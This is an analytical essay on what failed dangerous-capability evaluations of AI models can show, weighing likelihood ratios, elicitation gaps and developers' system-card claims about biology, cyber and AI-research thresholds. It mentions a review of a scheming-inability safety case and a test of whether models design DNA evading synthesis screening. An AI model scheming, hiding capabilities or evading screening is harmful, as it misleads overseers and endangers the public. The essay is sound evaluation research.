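Righetti gives the example of an AI company that worries about biological weapons. Its model might answer difficult biology questions as well as PhD students do, but making a laboratory procedure work takes more than knowing facts. The company could then test whether the model can troubleshoot failed experiments. The start-up Future House ran such a test and found that models did much worse than PhD researchers, which Righetti treats as reassuring. If the models had passed, sceptics could have replied that a novice wouldn't know what to ask or how to handle the equipment.

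Treating a failure as stronger evidence than a pass makes sense when the test is much easier than the real attack. Suppose 99 percent of dangerous models would pass, and 80 percent of harmless ones would too. A harmless model is then 20 times as likely to fail as a dangerous one (0.20/0.01), while a dangerous model is only about 1.2 times as likely to pass as a harmless one (0.99/0.80).

Righetti and CeSIA are mostly talking about different capabilities, which is why Righetti seems to contradict CeSIA's view that evaluations can prove that a capability is present but not that it is absent. When a model troubleshoots an experiment, that proves it can troubleshoot experiments, but not that it can help a terrorist make a weapon, which is the capability that concerns Righetti.

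He worries that companies will keep making their tests slightly harder without ever having one whose results would justify costly precautions. He proposes a "gold standard" trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each would get $50,000, a basic laboratory and perhaps three months. Half would have AI mentors, and the other half could only search the internet.

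A success in such a trial would be much stronger evidence of danger, but a failure would be weaker evidence of safety. If a dangerous model had only a 30 percent chance of succeeding and a harmless one had a 1 percent chance, a success would raise the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of 30, while a failure would lower them by a factor of only 1.4. The laboratory trial with 153 novices had this weakness, since very few people in either group finished the central tasks. Righetti's rule that failure probably means safety therefore becomes less reliable as developers adopt the harder tests he recommends, and they need both kinds of test.

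Even a failure on an easy test is reassuring only if the elicitation was good. Righetti acknowledges in a footnote that the human experts in the Future House study could use tools the models didn't have, and that web search or fine-tuning might have improved the models' scores.

### Whether evaluations can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but a model that fails might still succeed with more training, better tools, or a new way of interacting with it.

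Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, whose first score on a cybersecurity benchmark greatly understated its ability. It initially exploited only 5 percent of the benchmark's buffer overflow flaws (a common type of memory error). When Project Naptime gave the same model a better set-up, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

Barnett and Thiergart add that a model with only some of the skills for a dangerous task might learn the rest from information in its prompt. They conclude that a failed evaluation "does not on its own provide strong evidence" that a model lacks a capability.

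Evaluators can't test every form of elicitation, but they can set an upper bound on the success rate under the elicitation they used. If 299 independent attempts all fail, that bound is 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. Whether the bound is useful depends on how much better an attacker's elicitation could be.

Barnett and Thiergart accept this for misuse, at least in principle. If evaluators are better than any attacker at finding and bringing out dangerous capabilities, attackers will not find one that the evaluators missed. For a given task, an upper bound on the evaluators' success rate is then also an upper bound on the attackers', even if nobody knows how much better the evaluators are.

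Evaluators have some advantages over attackers, such as access to versions of a model without safety training and the ability to fine-tune it. They lose these advantages if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or an attacker steals them. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators could probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not a well-funded government, and that current evaluations are extremely likely to miss something important. Attackers can also use methods invented after the model's release.

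The comparison with attackers doesn't help when the concern is an AI system acting on its own, because the system might use abilities that no person has managed to bring out. Barnett and Thiergart think upper bounds on capability are much less achievable in that case.

### Three ways to report a null result

Suppose a model fails 50 independent attempts at a dangerous task. Its developer could truthfully write that it saw no sign of the capability, that it judges the success rate to be below 10 percent, or that it can't rule out a rate of 1 percent. All three statements fit the data, but they would leave readers with very different impressions.

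The claim "we saw no sign" requires the least evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, makes a claim of this kind about cybersecurity, reporting "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". A developer can write this after any test without a success, even one that could never have detected the capability. To judge how much evidence the claim provides, readers need to know how likely the test was to detect the capability if the model had it. A developer can also make this claim about a strong model. Opus 5.5 matched or beat both Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in the card.

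The phrase "consistent with" is similarly weak. Anthropic judges that Opus 5.5 is far from able to replace its researchers, and says that external testing was consistent with this. The card includes a summary by METR (2026), which had access to the model for 10 business days and tested its capabilities on five tasks. METR investigated whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, but wrote that its work was "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". A result can be consistent with a claim and still have a likelihood ratio of 1, or even count slightly against the claim. METR's findings may be better evidence than that, but readers can't tell from the word "consistent".

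A developer that judges a capability absent is stating a belief. To defend that belief, it has to define the capability, show that the results favour absence, and explain why they are strong enough to outweigh any earlier suspicion. Anthropic made such a judgement about novel chemical and biological weapons.

"We cannot rule it out" means the evidence for absence didn't meet the developer's standard. It isn't evidence that the capability is present, since a developer who had run no tests could say the same. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 provided a worrying level of help with weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. As a precaution, OpenAI similarly gave GPT-5 a High classification, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help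 a novice cause severe biological harm.

Further tests can turn such a doubt into a finding, as happened with OpenAI's early doubts about Astra's cybersecurity skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reported that the company had run more evaluations and now believed the model met the Critical threshold.

A precautionary classification also doesn't show that a model has a capability. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Once safeguards are in place, Anthropic may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed the threshold. That is a sensible use of effort, but it leaves the capability unconfirmed, so evaluators couldn't use such a model as a positive control.

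### Weaknesses as evidence of absence

A model crosses CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, if a well-resourced team that would normally need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists could use the model instead. The model would have to fill that role from designing the weapon to deploying it. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short, though with some uncertainty.

The evidence is more detailed than a score of zero. Anthropic cites the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration (it is often overconfident) and mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and dose figures that turned out to be guesses.

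Weaknesses like these can be better evidence than an unexplained failure because they suggest why the model would fall short. But they show that the capability is absent only if the missing skill is essential and the team using the model couldn't supply it. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often. A well-resourced team could include such people, so the errors may hinder it less than they would a novice. Anthropic also warns that some of the problems may have been worse in the version it tested, which had its safeguards removed. If so, the released model may be more capable than the tests suggested.

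Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biology experts' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often experts would recognise a model that deserved a 4. If each expert would do so half the time, and would never give a 4 to a lesser model, three independent ratings below 4 favour absence of the capability by a factor of 8. If each would recognise such a model only a fifth of the time, the factor is about 2. Evaluators could estimate this rate by having world-leading specialists answer through the same interface, without telling the raters.

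Some of Anthropic's results suggest the opposite. In one exercise, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

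This suggests that the model can make up for much of a biologist's lack of specialist knowledge, at least when writing a plan. It is weaker evidence that the model could replace a world-leading specialist through every stage of a weapons programme. Anthropic's conclusion may well be correct, but it depends on expert judgement about conflicting results, not on a test that the model clearly failed.

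### Comparing a model with its predecessor

For Opus 5.5, Anthropic relied partly on the earlier judgement about Mythos 5.1. It found that the two models differed only modestly and that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses Anthropic considered disqualifying. If each of those weaknesses is enough to keep a model below the threshold, Opus 5.5 is below it even if it improved in other ways.

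In June 2026, Anthropic used a simpler comparison to place Claude Sonnet 5 below its threshold for automating AI research. Sonnet 5 was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This argument requires only a ranking of the two models, so the units of measurement don't matter. If Mythos 5 is below the threshold and Sonnet 5 is less capable in the relevant respects, Sonnet 5 is below it too.

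Any mistake about the older model carries over to the new one. Suppose a reviewer is 90 percent sure that the older model is below the threshold and, independently, 90 percent sure that the new model is no more capable. Without other evidence, the reviewer can then be only 81 percent sure that the new model is below the threshold.

A ranking also can't show whether a new model is only "modestly" better than the last. Suppose capability could be measured on an interval scale, and the threshold was 10 points above the current model. If each new model gained 2 points, each would be only modestly better than the last, but the fifth would reach the threshold. Developers therefore have to estimate how far the newest model is from the threshold, as well as how much it improved.

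### GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, Astra and Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its main conclusions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI determined that both models reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biology and chemistry. It also determined that Astra reaches the High level for AI self-improvement and that Sol "does not reach" it.

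The claim about Sol is that the capability is absent, which requires more evidence than a claim that OpenAI saw no sign of it. In biology, OpenAI rated both models below the Critical level. Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating, but writes that he is "not so confident that they don't".

For part of the biology evidence, two leading experts in pandemic science used a version of Astra without its usual safeguards and tried to obtain sensitive information about known and new biological threats. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

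The experts used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge who was looking for dangerous ideas. Their result is therefore much stronger evidence about what such a person would get from the model early on than about what a specialist could get with detailed prompts and weeks of work.

Sequitur Research tested how much of a simulated laboratory project Astra could carry out on its own. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a threshold for a concerning result. The result may still be informative, but nobody can say whether Astra passed or failed until OpenAI sets a threshold.

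SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent assessment that included a version of the model without biological safeguards. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no "distinct step change in biological capabilities". Like Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, this result is reassuring only to the extent that the earlier models were safely below the level of concern.

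### Linking results to conclusions

Critics complained in 2025 that AI companies published test scores and a verdict without explaining how the scores supported the verdict. Some models had matched or beaten human experts on biology tests, yet their developers concluded that the models lacked dangerous capabilities. The critics wanted companies to say which results would change their conclusions.

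Readers need to know how the developer would have interpreted a high score before they can judge whether a low score is evidence at all. If the developer would have dismissed a high score as completely uninformative, it can't consistently treat a low score as reassuring. But it could still say that a high score would have been *weak* evidence, as Righetti does about easy tests.

Anthropic's manipulation result for Mythos 5.1 shows how to apply this check. A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated (too easy to separate the best models) and the people being manipulated were simulated. Saturation is a reason to discount high scores, but a low score on an easy test could still be informative. Using simulated people is a reason to discount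 low scores too, if real people respond differently.

Another test measures whether models can design DNA that evades the screening used by companies that make it. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only 1 of 10 pathogens. Anthropic warns that the automatic grading may reject designs that would work, which lowers the detection probability, and accept designs that wouldn't, which raises the false-alarm probability. Because neither probability is known, the low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. Anthropic plans to stop using the test.

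Some developers and reviewers grade claims in words. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses verbal grades instead of likelihood ratios. It found that Google DeepMind's evaluations moderately supported narrow claims about the tested behaviour but only weakly supported broader claims about deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". One claim in it that a problem is "very unlikely" has four supporting claims, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely".

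Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but verbal grades such as "moderate" don't show whether they do. Four independent results that each favour absence by a factor of 3 have a combined factor of 81, but if all four depend on the same observation, the combined factor is still 3.

### Which claims need a scale of evidence

Vieland and Seok want to measure evidence on a scale with a constant unit and an absolute zero, but most claims developers make about missing capabilities require much less.

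| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Failing this test counts against the capability | A detection probability above the false-alarm probability |
| The new model is below the threshold because an older, more capable one is | A reliable ranking, and good evidence about the older model |
| Attackers will succeed in less than 1 percent of attempts | An upper bound on the success rate, and elicitation at least as good as theirs |
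| The capability is probably absent | A likelihood ratio and prior odds |
| Several results together make a strong case | Likelihood ratios, and a way to account for shared flaws |
| The evidence of absence is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity | A measure of evidence that means the same in both |

Righetti's claim about failed tests requires more than knowing which way the evidence points, because "probably safe" is a statement about belief. Barnett and Thiergart object mainly to the upper bound in the third row. A better scale of evidence wouldn't answer their objection, because evaluators would still have to show that their elicitation was as good as an attacker's.

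AISI advises that confidence should fall as results approach the threshold, but doesn't say by how much. A regulator turning this into a rule, such as requiring twice as much evidence for every 10 points closer to the threshold, would have to decide whether "twice as much" means doubling the likelihood ratio or doubling the bits of evidence.

Hacking's doubt about likelihood ratios from unrelated studies applies to the comparison between biology and cybersecurity in the last row, unless the reviewer is willing to use prior odds.
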